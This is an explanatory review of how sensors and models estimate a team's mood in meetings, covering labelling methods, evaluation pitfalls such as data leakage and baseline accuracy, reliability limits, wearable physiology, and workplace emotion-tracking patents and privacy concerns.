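# Inferring group mood from workplace sensors: accuracy, misreading and privacy

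## What group mood is and how sensors are used to estimate it

Group mood is the mood that a team shares. Computer systems can estimate it from people's posture, heart rate, skin conductance, voices, faces or words. In a fictional example, four colleagues meet in a room where every chair has pressure sensors under its legs. Half an hour in, a small display on the table changes to the word "tense". A computer program produced the word from the way the four had shifted in their seats, without anyone asking them how they felt. Most parts of this example exist. A university meeting room has such chairs, and researchers have proposed or built several sorts of display.

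### Emotion, mood and group mood

Affect is the general word for feeling states, including emotions and moods. An emotion is a brief response to a particular event, such as a flash of anger when a colleague interrupts. A mood lasts longer, is more diffuse and has no single clear cause. In *Towards GroupSense*, Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2026), who built the chairs, describe mood as the background colour of experience. They say irritability can feel like a mild form of anger.

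Researchers often reduce a feeling to two numbers, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Tense is unpleasant and activated, bored is unpleasant and low in arousal, and cheerful is pleasant and activated. In the chair study, people chose among nine cartoon figures, and the researchers converted each choice into a valence score and an arousal score. Cheerful became 1 and 1, and neutral became 0 and 0. Heart rate and skin conductance follow arousal much better than valence, so detecting that four people are activated is not enough to distinguish a tense meeting from a lively one.

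Group mood, which psychologists also call group affective tone, is a mood that the members of a group share at a given time. The term has two senses. In the first, it is the sum of the members' own moods, so four tense people make a tense team. In the second, it is a state of the group that affects its members, so someone who arrives cheerful becomes guarded within ten minutes because everyone else is. *Dynamics of Collective Group Affect* (Prabhu, Tsfasman and colleagues, 2025) combines both senses in one definition, in which members' expressed feelings form a group state that shapes what they feel next.

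Measurement has mostly followed the first sense. Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Smart Workplaces* that researchers generally ask each member for a rating and take the average. The average can mislead. If two colleagues are cheerful (valence 1) and two are irritated (valence −1), the team's mean valence is 0, the same as for four neutral people. Most of the work groups that psychologists have studied share a mood, but in others the members feel different things, and no single word on a display can be correct. The chair study allowed for this. Participants first reported their own feelings, then discussed and reported the group's, and the researchers counted a stretch of meeting as "aligned" only where the group reported a shared mood other than neutral.

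### From the sensor to the display

The chair study recorded 46 people in 14 groups during meetings that were already in their calendars. A load cell, which measures force, sat under each chair leg and took two readings a second. At that rate, the four colleagues' chairs would produce 76,800 readings in 40 minutes.

The next step is to clean the data. Wu and colleagues subtracted the signal of an empty chair, which captures sensor drift, and discarded readings more than two standard deviations from the mean. This rule treats faulty readings and abrupt real movements alike. Data from sensors worn on the body also need rescaling before programs compare people, because electrodermal activity, the change in skin conductance that sweat glands cause, differs in strength from one person to the next.

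The program then cuts the recording into windows and describes each by a few numbers, called features. The chair study used one-minute windows that started every 30 seconds, which would give 79 windows in a 40-minute meeting. The four load cells together show where on the seat a person's weight is centred, and one feature, posture activity, is the average distance this point moves from one second to the next. There is no agreed window length. Wu and colleagues tried 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes and found one minute the most stable, while Prabhu and colleagues settled on 15 seconds after the people rating their videos found 20 seconds too long to catch the changes.

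To estimate mood from measurements of movement, the program needs labels, which are moods that people have recorded, and a model that learns which features go with which labels. The chair study reports how features and moods vary together, but it didn't train a model to estimate mood. Prabhu and colleagues did train one, on 35 recorded video-call discussions. Eight psychology students rated the group's arousal and valence in every 15-second window on a scale from 1 to 9, with at least five students rating each window. The features came from sound (pitch, loudness, speech rate) and video (facial muscle movements, head position). Training adjusts the model until its output comes close to the labels, so problems with the labels, including disagreement between raters, affect the model too. Some recent work uses a model instead of human raters. In *Social-Qwen* (2026), a large vision-language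 model generates "pseudo labels" for each participant's valence, arousal and engagement, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them. Agreement with these labels shows how well the smaller model copies the larger one, but doesn't show whether either correctly estimates how people felt.

Data from four people has to be combined into one estimate for the team. The simplest method is averaging, which the chair study did with its features, minute by minute. Prabhu and colleagues compared two richer methods. The first measured synchrony, the similarity between two members' signals over the same stretch of time, for each of the six pairs in a team of four, and summarised the results by their average, spread, minimum and maximum. The second was a graph neural network, a model that treats each member as a point linked to every other member and learns how much weight to give each link. A further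 component carried information from one time window to the next, to try to capture the second sense of group mood, in which the group's state a moment ago affects its members now.

The system produces one or two numbers, and someone has to decide at which values the display changes to "tense". Wu and colleagues would rather avoid the word, and recommend small displays at the edge of attention that use ambiguous or metaphorical images. *Designing Whispa* (Lou and Hu, 2026) presents a similar prototype, an inflatable tabletop that responds to collective stress in small meetings. An alert on a manager's screen could use the same number.

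### Reading the scores

An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what score a program would get by always guessing the most common answer. Suppose a meeting yields 80 windows, and raters label 60 of them "not tense" and 20 "tense". A program that always answers "not tense" would be right 75% of the time without using any sensor data, so a system with 78% accuracy beats it by only three percentage points.

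Many studies report macro-F1 instead, which is harder to inflate in this way. The F1 score for a class combines the share of windows assigned to the class that belong there with the share of windows belonging there that the program finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that always outputs "not tense" has an F1 of 0.86 for that class and 0 for "tense", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

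When the output is a number on a scale, researchers use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. If ranking a team's windows by movement gives the same order as ranking them by arousal, the rank correlation is 1. In a straight-line relation, a correlation of 0.3 means that one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Ordinary correlation is also unaffected by constant errors. If raters give three windows 3, 5 and 7 and a model gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1 even though every answer is two points too high. The concordance correlation coefficient penalises this shift and comes to 0.57. On this measure, the best model of Prabhu and colleagues reached 0.42 for arousal and 0.51 for valence, which shows a real relation but leaves plenty of room for error at any given moment.

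How researchers choose the test data can matter more than any of this. The easy way is to shuffle the windows from all recordings and set aside a random fifth for testing. In *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell baseline, stress and amusement apart from the wrist skin conductance of 15 people. The network scored a macro-F1 of 0.997 with this method, but only 0.579 when each test used a person whose data had played no part in training.

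Part of the reason is that the windows overlapped. In that experiment each 60-second window started a quarter of a second after the one before, so neighbouring windows had 99.6% of their data in common, and a random split put near-copies of the test windows into the training set. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the general rule that windows of length L with a step of s share (L − s)/L of their samples with each neighbour. In matched runs on sensor data, widening the step from 2 samples to 100 lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256. The chair study's windows share half their data with each neighbour. If they had been split at random, with four fifths for training and one fifth for testing, about 96% of the test windows would have overlapped with a training window.

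Removing the overlap would not close the gap, though, because sensor readings also vary between people and between occasions. A model can learn to recognize one person's level of skin conductance and link it to stress only because that person was stressed for most of the recording. *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, which recorded pilots during real flight training, found scores 0.22 higher on average when windows from the same pilot could be in both the training and test data. The best score for stress under that arrangement was 0.853. It fell to 0.529 when the researchers held out a whole trial by the same pilot, so training on data from the same person was of little help on a new occasion.

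*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a model's performance on the recordings at hand, on a later recording of the same people, and on a new person. It also warns against counting windows as independent tests. Fourteen 40-minute meetings, divided as in the chair study, would yield 1,106 windows but still cover only 14 groups.

A model that estimates team mood has to be tested on groups that are entirely absent from its training data. Colleagues in one meeting share a topic, a room and a pace of talking, so a model trained on half of the meeting may rely on those shared features rather than on signs of mood. Prabhu and colleagues kept every speaker in the test data out of the training data. Each participant belonged to only one group, so the test groups were new as well. This makes their modest figures more informative than many higher ones.

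Even a test on unseen people can overstate performance. Chai and colleagues found that the score rose from 0.579 to 0.696 when they rescaled each new person's signal using statistics from that person's entire recording, including parts recorded after the moment being classified. A device doesn't have that recording when someone first puts it on. Of 50 published studies that used the same dataset, only five reported which data they used to set the scale.

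Emotion is hardest to detect in daily life when the system has no earlier data from the person. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) used smartwatch pulse recordings from 24 people and their 3,066 answers to whether they had felt an intense emotion some minutes earlier. On people left out of the training data, every method had a macro-F1 between 0.43 and 0.48, including always guessing the most common answer (0.43) and guessing at random (0.46). The sensor was working, since the same kind of signal could be used to tell whether people were moving or still with a score of 0.88. Training only on a person's own earlier days raised the score for emotion detection to 0.54, against 0.49 for random guesses on the same test days. This was one dataset about single emotions outside meetings, so it does not settle how well a team's mood can be read. But it suggests that the four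 colleagues would have to supply days of labelled personal data before a pulse-based system did even slightly better than chance for them.

### Who wants the readings

Designers of meeting rooms want to use estimates of group mood as feedback for the people in the room. Many employees consider most of their meetings ineffective, and Wu and colleagues (2025) hope that teams that can see their own state will work together better. They asked eight workgroups to sketch how the mood of a meeting had developed, then discussed with the groups how a room might respond to mood, for instance by adapting the lighting.

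Employers and software companies also cite wellbeing as a reason to use these systems. ITPro's *Microsoft patents tech to combat employee stress* describes a Microsoft patent for a system that would compute an "anxiety score" from heart rate and blood pressure while someone writes an email or sits in a meeting, and would suggest a break. Applicants for workplace patents in this field also claim that their systems would raise productivity and help managers decide whom to promote or dismiss. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) studied what such proposals would mean for workers, and they warn that the technology can fail unnoticed and that its errors can still enter high-stakes decisions.

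Large technology companies continue to file patents for technology that tracks emotions. In August 2026, The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) listed filings from Microsoft on recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon on tracking emotions through the voice, and Nvidia on inferring emotions from audio. The newest filing on the list, from Meta, was published on 2 July 2026, according to Express News' *Meta patents AI device that tracks your mood* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) reports that it describes a wearable device that would transcribe what a person says and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Some filings give users some control. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft may use emotion detection for richer work meetings* describes a Microsoft design for online meetings in which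 people whose resting face looks like a frown could register it as neutral, or hide negative emotions altogether.

A patent filing shows interest in an idea but does not require a working product. Most patents never reach the market, according to The Irish Times. The same article describes a prototype from the office-space company WeWork that used a camera to score workers' happiness and gave high marks for an uncomfortable smile. The idea went no further. Other companies sell emotion recognition. The start-up Imentiv AI offers to read the emotions of job candidates from their faces and voices. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* reports that MorphCast, another vendor, moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU banned most emotion recognition at work. It also cites an estimate that the global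 market will triple to nine billion dollars by 2030.

It is much less clear how many employers use such products. The consulting firm Gartner finds that nearly two thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but that figure includes location tracking, keystroke logs and screenshots, so it gives little indication of how many monitor mood. The sensing chairs and the inflatable tabletop, which were designed for teams from the start, are still research prototypes.

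## What a mood reading is checked against

When a meeting-room display changes to "tense", the reading can only be compared with a label that a person gave to the same part of the meeting, because there is no independent standard for a team's mood. A mood-sensing system's accuracy is therefore its agreement with the people who supplied the labels. If they misjudged the mood, a system that reproduces their labels will score well even though its readings are wrong.

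Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) argue in *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* that emotions may have no ground truth. People hide what they feel, fail to notice it, or have trouble putting it into words, so their reports can be wrong. An observer sees only what the person lets show. The person and the observer are likely to agree when an emotion is strong and unmixed, but such emotions are rare in ordinary conversation.

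### Four kinds of label

The most direct label is a self-report during the meeting. A member answers a short question about how they feel right now, so the answer depends little on memory. But every question interrupts the meeting, so researchers can't ask often. One question every ten minutes gives four labels per person in 40 minutes, while the windows of the chair study would give 79 readings to check.

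Having people rate their feelings afterwards, while watching a video of themselves, avoids interrupting them. Park and colleagues had pairs of people debate for about ten minutes, gave them a 15-minute break, and then asked each to rate a recording of themselves in five-second steps. This yielded about 130 labels per person. But memory for feelings is biased, and people watching the video see their own face much as an observer would. The experimenters told participants to report what they had felt and ignore what their face showed, but it's hard to know how well anyone can do that.

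A label that the group agrees on comes closest to the idea of mood as a state of the group. The members talk about how the meeting feels and settle on one answer, as participants in the chair study did after reporting their own feelings. But they do this in front of each other, so a colleague who found the meeting tense may keep quiet if the manager opens with "I thought that went well". The label will then be the same as if everyone had agreed. The discussion may also change the group's mood.

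Observer ratings are the easiest to collect in large numbers. Several people can rate the same recording, nobody has to interrupt the meeting, and researchers can calculate how well the raters agree. But observers judge expressions, and people manage their expressions in meetings.

### How far self, partner and outsider disagree

K-EmoCon allows a direct comparison because it has three kinds of label for the same moments. In pairs, 32 students at a Korean university debated in English whether Jeju island should accept Yemeni refugees. Each student then watched the videos and rated themselves and their partner. Five outside raters later rated everyone from the same videos, so each person has seven ratings for every five-second window.

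Park and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They first subtracted each rater's most frequent answer from all of that rater's answers. Someone who rates a debater's cheerfulness 3 and then 4 counts as agreeing with someone who gives 1 and then 2, since both noticed the same rise. Even on this lenient measure, agreement was generally low.

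For arousal, 22 of the 32 participants agreed more with the outsiders than with the partner who sat across the table. Park and colleagues say the pattern needs further study. One possible reason is that the outsiders' rating was a majority vote of five people, which cancels some individual errors, while the partner's was a single opinion. Another is that the partner was busy trying to win a debate. Debaters also tend to hold back their feelings, so more relaxed conversations might show better agreement.

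*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service interactions, also found low agreement, with an average alpha of 0.21 between participants' own emotion labels and those of an outside annotator. A program that reproduced all of such an annotator's answers would agree with the participants no better than the annotator did.

Two people in the same conversation can also experience it differently. *Estimating the valence and arousal of dyadic conversations* covers 84 people who talked in pairs for 20 minutes and rated each interval of the conversation for valence and arousal on nine-point scales. Partners' ratings differed on average by 1.23 points for valence and 1.77 for arousal. These differences are large, given that one person's highest and lowest ratings in the whole conversation were typically only 3 to 3.5 points apart. The experimenters deliberately caused some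 of the disagreement by giving secret prompts to one partner at a time.

The disagreement seems to be worst in unpleasant conversations. In *Automated classification of conversation valence and arousal using autonomic nervous system responses*, 51 pairs each held four conversations designed to be pleasant or unpleasant and lively or calm. Partners' valence ratings differed by an average of 0.6 points in the pleasant, lively conversations and 2.4 points in the unpleasant, lively ones. If teams behave the same way, a single group label is least dependable in the meetings where a display would show "tense".

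Using sound and video, outside raters in the same study assigned 69.6% of the 204 conversations to the right one of the four types, where guessing would give 25%. Only three of their errors concerned valence (pleasant or unpleasant), so nearly all the others came from confusing lively with calm. But a rating counted as right if it matched the scenario the researchers had set up, and telling a staged pleasant conversation from a staged unpleasant one is much easier than tracking small shifts in an ordinary meeting.

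### Comments in the meeting and private summaries

People may not say in a meeting what they would say in private, which matters for a system that analyses words. Murray (2016), in *Uncovering Hidden Sentiment in Meetings*, compared the two using the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded meetings. In the part Murray used, groups of four played staff at a company designing a remote control. Each group met four times, and after each meeting the members wrote short summaries that the others didn't see, including any problems that had come up. This gave 302 pairs, each made up of one person's spoken comments and that person's summary.

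Murray scored both texts with a word list that gives positive words 1 to 5 points and negative words −1 to −5, increased the weight of the negative values by half, and averaged the values of each text's listed words. If people wrote as they had spoken, the meeting score would predict the summary score, but it predicted it poorly. The mean squared error was 0.416, which means a typical miss of about 0.64 when most scores lay between −1 and 1.

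A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, reduced the error to 0.175, or a typical miss of 0.42. It used the positive and negative words a person had spoken, their speaking time, hesitations such as "um", and the length of the meeting. Leaving out the positive and negative words raised the error only to 0.18.

This evidence that the models can infer people's feelings is weaker than it looks. Murray compared the models only with the assumption that both scores are the same, not with the simpler method of giving everyone the average summary score. That method might also beat copying the meeting score, because copying carries over the noise in what people happened to say. Murray also doesn't describe keeping the four members of a meeting together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so the models' reported performance may be inflated.

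Murray had expected the private summaries to be more negative, but they were slightly more positive. In these data, polite comments did not hide discontent. That may say little about real workplaces, since the participants' jobs did not depend on the remote control. A meeting summary is also not a report of the writer's mood, and the word list ignored negation, so "not good" counted as positive. Still, the comparison shows that spoken comments are a poor stand-in for what the same person writes in private, even when the stakes are low.

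### What raters can see and hear

Observers' labels also depend on which parts of the recording they get. Sharma and Chanel (2023), in *Annotations from speech and heart rate*, tested this with recordings of pairs who worked together remotely on a slogan against violence at school. Each rater followed one participant for ten minutes and continuously recorded how aroused that person seemed. Some raters heard the participant's speech, some an artificial heartbeat generated from the participant's heart recording, and some both. All could read subtitles of the conversation and see the participant's screen. Six raters per condition rated each of the 25 participants, for a total of 450 raters, each rating once.

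Sharma and Chanel averaged the ratings in sets of three and compared the averages using the concordance correlation. Within a condition, agreement was 0.38 for speech, 0.39 for the heartbeat and 0.36 for both together. Between conditions, it fell to 0.28. So raters judged a heartbeat about as consistently as a voice, but formed a different impression from it. All the raters had the same subtitles and screen, which probably accounts for part of the 0.28.

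They then trained models on speech, on heart rate and on both, and tested them on people left out of the training data. The speech model was better than the heart-rate model at predicting labels based on speech, but worse at predicting those based on the heartbeat. The models did not differ significantly on labels based on both sounds. This may explain why heart rate adds little to voice and video in many studies, where raters had only voice and video to go on. Sharma and Chanel cite an earlier experiment by Katada and colleagues in which physiological signals were better at predicting people's own reports, and speech was better at predicting observers' labels.

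They recommend giving raters physiological feedback as well. But a rater who hears a faster heartbeat and moves the marker up has built heart rate into the label, so a heart-rate model that predicts the label may only have learned the rater's rule. These recordings had no continuous self-reports, so the experiment can't show which of the three sets of labels came closest to what people felt.

In *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), raters who heard a speaker's utterances in context came closer to the speaker's own ratings of valence and arousal than raters who heard them in random order. Cutting a meeting into clips and shuffling them would therefore make the labels worse. Some meeting-room systems record only video, and labels based on those recordings may also be less accurate, judging by the title of *Sound is essential for observers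 to accurately assess unsuccessful conversations*.

Raters can agree and still be wrong. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that language models labelling emotions in written posts agreed with each other more than human annotators did. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, which would then be counted as consistency. This affects any system that learns from a model's "pseudo labels".

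### Rating a group every fifteen seconds

All of these labels describe individuals or pairs, but Prabhu and colleagues collected labels for the group as a whole. They studied 35 video discussions about people's experiences of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each group had three to six participants, who were strangers at first and met three times over two weeks. A professional facilitator led each session.

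Much of the work went into training the eight student raters. Four of them tried the procedure on three videos and met to discuss it. They found the extreme points of a standard picture-based scale too strong for ordinary discussion, so the researchers replaced it with plain numbers. The researchers chose a 15-second clip from the recordings as an example of each number, so that a 7 would mean roughly the same to every rater. The students also noticed that one facilitator dominated the conversation, and the researchers dropped the nine discussions that person had led.

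The students watched every discussion in full, once to rate arousal and once to rate valence. They counted the facilitator as a member of the group and were told to rate only what people expressed. A sarcastic remark delivered with a smile counted as pleasant even if its content was not. The labels therefore describe the mood a group displays, and Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that people at work may pretend to be happy or show less than they feel. The researchers had no self-reports to compare with the labels.

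Prabhu and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Averaged over pairs of raters, kappa was 0.41 for arousal and 0.58 for valence, which they call moderate. The correlations between raters were 0.51 for arousal and 0.64 for valence. These are respectable values for a difficult task. For comparison, Prabhu and colleagues cite a well-known set of recordings in which raters judged individuals, with correlations of 0.435 for arousal and 0.407 for valence.

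Averaging several raters makes the labels much steadier. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the consistency of the combined rating, was 0.82 for arousal and 0.89 for valence. The final label was a weighted average that gave more weight to raters who agreed more with the others in a given discussion. This reduces the effect of careless rating, but also the influence of a rater who noticed something the others missed.

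The resulting labels cover a narrow range. Arousal averaged 5.10 with a standard deviation of 0.88, and valence 4.84 with a standard deviation of 0.90. Strongly angry or deeply relaxed moments were absent, perhaps because strangers are polite. This matters for a display meant to detect tension, because these discussions provide few examples of a tense group for training a model.

#### When members become more alike

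Prabhu and colleagues also examined whether members' faces and voices become more alike (convergence) or less alike (divergence). They measured the spread of signals across the group, such as how much members differ in pitch, and the average synchrony over all pairs of members. For each measure, they fitted a curve to see how it varied with the group's mood.

Members tended to diverge when the mood was neutral (rated 4 to 6) and to converge when it was strongly pleasant or unpleasant, especially when it was pleasant. The graph neural network's learned weights showed a similar pattern. Each member had at least one strong link to another in emotional moments, but all links were weak in neutral moments.

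However, the relations are loose. In the tables of the 2024 preprint, the strongest single measure for valence was how closely members' cheek-raising, part of smiling, moved together. It accounted for 18.5% of the variation, and Prabhu and colleagues report about 1% for differences in pitch. There is also little data at the ends of the curve, since a valence of 8 is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The raters were also watching the faces being measured. If four people laugh at once, a rater will give a high score because of the laughter, so some link between shared smiling and a pleasant label is almost guaranteed. The network's weights don't independently confirm this link, because the network learned them by predicting these labels.

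#### What the models achieved

The graph network scored highest, with 0.51 for valence and 0.42 for arousal, although Prabhu and colleagues give the arousal score as 0.41 in one place. The model using hand-designed measures of synchrony reached 0.45 and 0.40, so the network's advantage was mostly in valence. Both models used sound and video together, which worked better than either alone. Video was more useful than sound overall.

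Synchrony helped with video but not with sound. In the preprint, adding it to simple averages of the video features raised the mean score from 0.360 to 0.401. For sound, synchrony alone scored 0.209, against 0.244 for the simple averages. This is probably because most members of a group are silent at any moment, which leaves few voices to compare, while silent members' faces can still be compared. Including the preceding windows also improved the scores, most consistently for the graph network.

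The test set was about a fifth of the data, or roughly seven discussions. Each group met up to three times, so those seven could come from as few as three groups, and a different choice of test groups might have given noticeably different scores. Prabhu and colleagues also point out that the results don't show how the model would do with colleagues who have worked together for years.

### Choosing the easy cases

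Testing only on moments that raters agree about can raise scores. Hung and Gatica-Perez (2010) did this in *Estimating Cohesion in Small Groups using Audio-Visual Nonverbal Behavior*, a study of cohesion, or how strongly a group holds together. The method would work the same way for mood.

Hung and Gatica-Perez took 120 two-minute segments, mostly from the same remote-control meetings that Murray used. Three people rated each segment by answering 27 questions, such as whether the team had good rapport. Hung and Gatica-Perez kept the 61 segments on which the raters' weighted kappa was above 0.3, a level they describe as low. The raters agreed most at the two ends of the cohesion scale, so this step mainly removed the groups in the middle. Of the remaining segments, 50 showed high cohesion and 11 showed low cohesion.

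The best single measure was the total time members paused between their own turns, which is long when people let each other speak. It classified 90% of the segments correctly. Hung and Gatica-Perez compare this with 50% for random guessing, but labelling all 61 segments "high" would be correct for 50 of them, or 82%.

The measure correctly identified about nine of the 11 segments with low cohesion, while the program that always answers "high" would miss all of them. But 11 segments is a small sample for a claim about meetings in general. The researchers also held out one segment at a time rather than one team at a time, so the training data could include other segments from the same team.

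A system in a real meeting room can't skip unclear segments like the other 59. If it stayed 90% accurate on the clear segments but was only 50% accurate on the unclear ones, its accuracy over all 120 would be about 70%. Even this estimate depends on the unclear segments having a right answer, when three people who watched them could not agree on one. Separate scores for clear and unclear segments, along with the share of segments the researchers removed, would be more informative.

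### The ceiling that noisy labels set

Keeping the difficult cases has a cost of its own, since noise in the labels limits the score that any sensor can reach. The size of this limit follows from a standard formula. Suppose each sensor reading is a true signal plus random error, and each label is a true mood plus random error. The reliability of either one is the share of its variance that is not error. If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing to how readings and labels vary together, but they do make both more spread out. Correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so it shrinks:

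observed correlation = true correlation × √(sensor reliability × label reliability)

If the labels have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect sensor, with a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, would have an observed correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. With the same labels, a more realistic sensor with a reliability of 0.7 and a true correlation of 0.6 would have an observed correlation of 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.35. A buyer who sees 0.35 can't tell from that number alone whether the sensor or the labels are bad.

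Noise between raters is not the main problem with the group ratings of Prabhu and colleagues. If Cronbach's alpha is taken as the reliability of the labels, a model's correlation with the ratings could reach √0.82, or 0.91, for arousal and √0.89, or 0.94, for valence. The best scores were only about half as high. The comparison is rough because the scores are concordance correlations, which are stricter than the ordinary correlations used for the ceiling, but the gap leaves a lot of room for better models.

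With a single rater, the ceiling would have been much lower. The correlation between two raters estimates the reliability of one of them. For arousal, that correlation was about 0.51, which gives a ceiling of 0.71. Using five raters per window raised the ceiling by 0.2 without any change to the sensors.

Reliability accounts only for random error, not for errors that raters share. If all five raters take a polite smile for good humour, they agree perfectly and the formula treats their label as sound. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* notes that, for personality, the match between self-reports and observers' ratings depends on rater reliability and on how much opportunity people have to show a trait in a short task. A sensor and a rater can also make the same error, for example when both rely on the face. Their agreement can then exceed the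 formula's limit without the sensor reading the mood any more accurately.

The difference between the observers' label and what the team feels adds further error. Suppose a model's output correlates 0.5 with the label, and the label correlates 0.5 with what the team would report in private. If the model's errors in predicting the label are uncorrelated with that private report, the output's correlation with the report is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

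### Combining the members' readings

Averaging the members' readings removes some of the error. How much depends on whether their errors are related. Let each of n readings have an error with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the average error is then:

variance of the mean = s² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The formula comes from adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and dividing by n². For four people whose errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is s²/4, so the typical error falls to 0.5s. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.625s² and the error falls only to 0.79s.

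When people share a room, a system can easily misread them all in the same way. Heat makes everyone sweat, so a system that reads sweat as arousal will overestimate arousal in all four colleagues at once. A noisy fan affects every microphone, and poor light affects the image of every face. Adding people does little to reduce these shared errors, as the table shows.

| Team size | Error of the average, r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
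|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50s | 0.66s | 0.79s |
| 8 | 0.35s | 0.59s | 0.75s |
| 20 | 0.22s | 0.54s | 0.72s |

The error can't fall below s√r, however large the team is. When r is 0.5, that limit is 0.71s. To reduce the error further, the system has to deal with the shared cause, for instance by measuring the room temperature and correcting for it.

Raters can also share an error that averaging doesn't remove. For example, eight students who learned the scale from the same clips may have the same mistaken idea of what a 7 looks like. Cronbach's alpha doesn't reveal the mistake, because it counts whatever the raters have in common as signal.

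As a rough example of the two formulas together, suppose a team's true valence varies with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, as the group labels of Prabhu and colleagues did, and each member's reading is typically off by 1 point. If the errors are independent, the average of four readings has a reliability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or 0.76. If the errors correlate at r = 0.5, the reliability falls to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.625), or 0.56. Against labels with a reliability of 0.5, the system's correlation could reach at most 0.62 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, even if the sensors respond only to mood and random error.

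## Heart rate, skin conductance and synchrony between people

Many systems that estimate feelings from the body use a wristband to record pulse and electrodermal activity. Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on wearable sensors in *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition* and found that 87% of the studies measured heart activity and 76% measured electrodermal activity. Both signals respond to arousal, but also to many things unrelated to feelings.

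### What a wristband measures

A wristband measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, so less returns at each heartbeat, when the vessels are fullest. The time between dips is the interval between beats. Intervals of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.80 seconds average 0.83 seconds, which is a heart rate of 72 beats a minute. Researchers also compute heart rate variability, a measure of how much the intervals differ. One common version squares the differences between successive intervals, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 0.1 seconds here.

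To measure electrodermal activity, a device applies a small voltage across two electrodes on the skin and measures how easily current passes between them. Sweat contains salts that conduct electricity, so conductance rises when the sweat glands are active. The signal combines a slowly drifting baseline with short peaks that often follow particular events. Programs usually compute the average level, the number of peaks and their height. Researchers often measure at the palm or fingers, where sweat glands are dense, but electrodes there interfere with typing, so products for everyday use tend to measure at the wrist.

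Grassi, Calefato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Engagement in Hybrid Meetings*, divided each skin-conductance signal into five equal levels and the meeting into 30-second intervals. An interval counted as "arousing" if the signal rose by at least one level. They used the ratio of arousing to other intervals as a feature, which makes it possible to compare short and long meetings. A 40-minute meeting has 80 intervals, so a person with 16 arousing ones would have a ratio of 16 to 64, or 0.25.

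### Why cheerful and irritated people look alike

Two sets of nerves control the body's automatic functions. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and the parasympathetic branch returns it to rest. The heart responds to both, but the sweat glands respond only to the sympathetic branch. This makes skin conductance a fairly direct measure of arousal and may also affect whether the law treats such readings as neural data.

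The sympathetic branch becomes active in both pleasant and unpleasant excitement. Bota, Brito and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world dataset of group emotion experiences based on physiological data*, and Schmidt and colleagues both draw on a 2010 review by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig, who compared the bodily changes that studies had found for different emotions. Four of them show the problem:

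| Emotion | Valence | Heart rate | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | unpleasant | rises | rises |
| Happiness | pleasant | rises | rises |
| Sadness without crying | unpleasant | falls | falls |
| Contentment | pleasant | falls | falls |

A program with only heart rate and skin conductance could separate the first two rows from the last two, but not anger from happiness. If a manager announces a reorganisation that delights one colleague and infuriates another, both may have a fast pulse and damp skin.

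Heart rate variability is ambiguous too. In the same review, it rose for amusement, joy and one kind of disgust but fell for happiness. These are tendencies across many studies, and Schmidt and colleagues warn that individuals can respond very differently to the same event. They also describe telling motivating stress from harmful stress with wearable sensors as a largely unsolved problem, and an employer would need to make that distinction to detect overwork.

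### What else moves the signals

Physical activity raises heart rate and makes people sweat, so someone who hurries up the stairs to a meeting can look agitated for the first few minutes. Heat and humidity affect skin conductance, and caffeine can raise it. Movement, outside light and a badly placed sensor all disturb the pulse signal, and skin tone affects how much light the skin absorbs. A movement sensor in the wristband can help a program recognise walking, but not the effects of caffeine or a warm room.

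In meetings, a high heart rate may only mean that the person is speaking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborative Learning Quality Classification Through Physiological Synchrony Recorded by Wearable Biosensors* that talking changes a person's breathing and therefore their heart rhythm, but they know of no evidence that ordinary talking affects skin conductance.

Sensors also lose contact. Bota and colleagues recorded film audiences with electrodes on the palm and a pulse sensor on a finger. They classed 105 of 241 skin-conductance recordings as low quality, mostly because the reading was close to zero for more than 7% of the session. Gel electrodes came loose during two-hour films, wireless connections dropped out, and some devices were switched on while nobody was wearing them. A program that treated the near-zero readings as real would infer that someone with a loose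 electrode was very calm. The pulse sensor did better, with 42 low-quality recordings.

### How researchers calculate synchrony

Synchrony measures compare how people's signals change over time. If a remark makes the whole team tense, everyone's skin conductance should rise at roughly the same time, whatever each person's usual level. The same approach works for other signals, such as how people move in their chairs.

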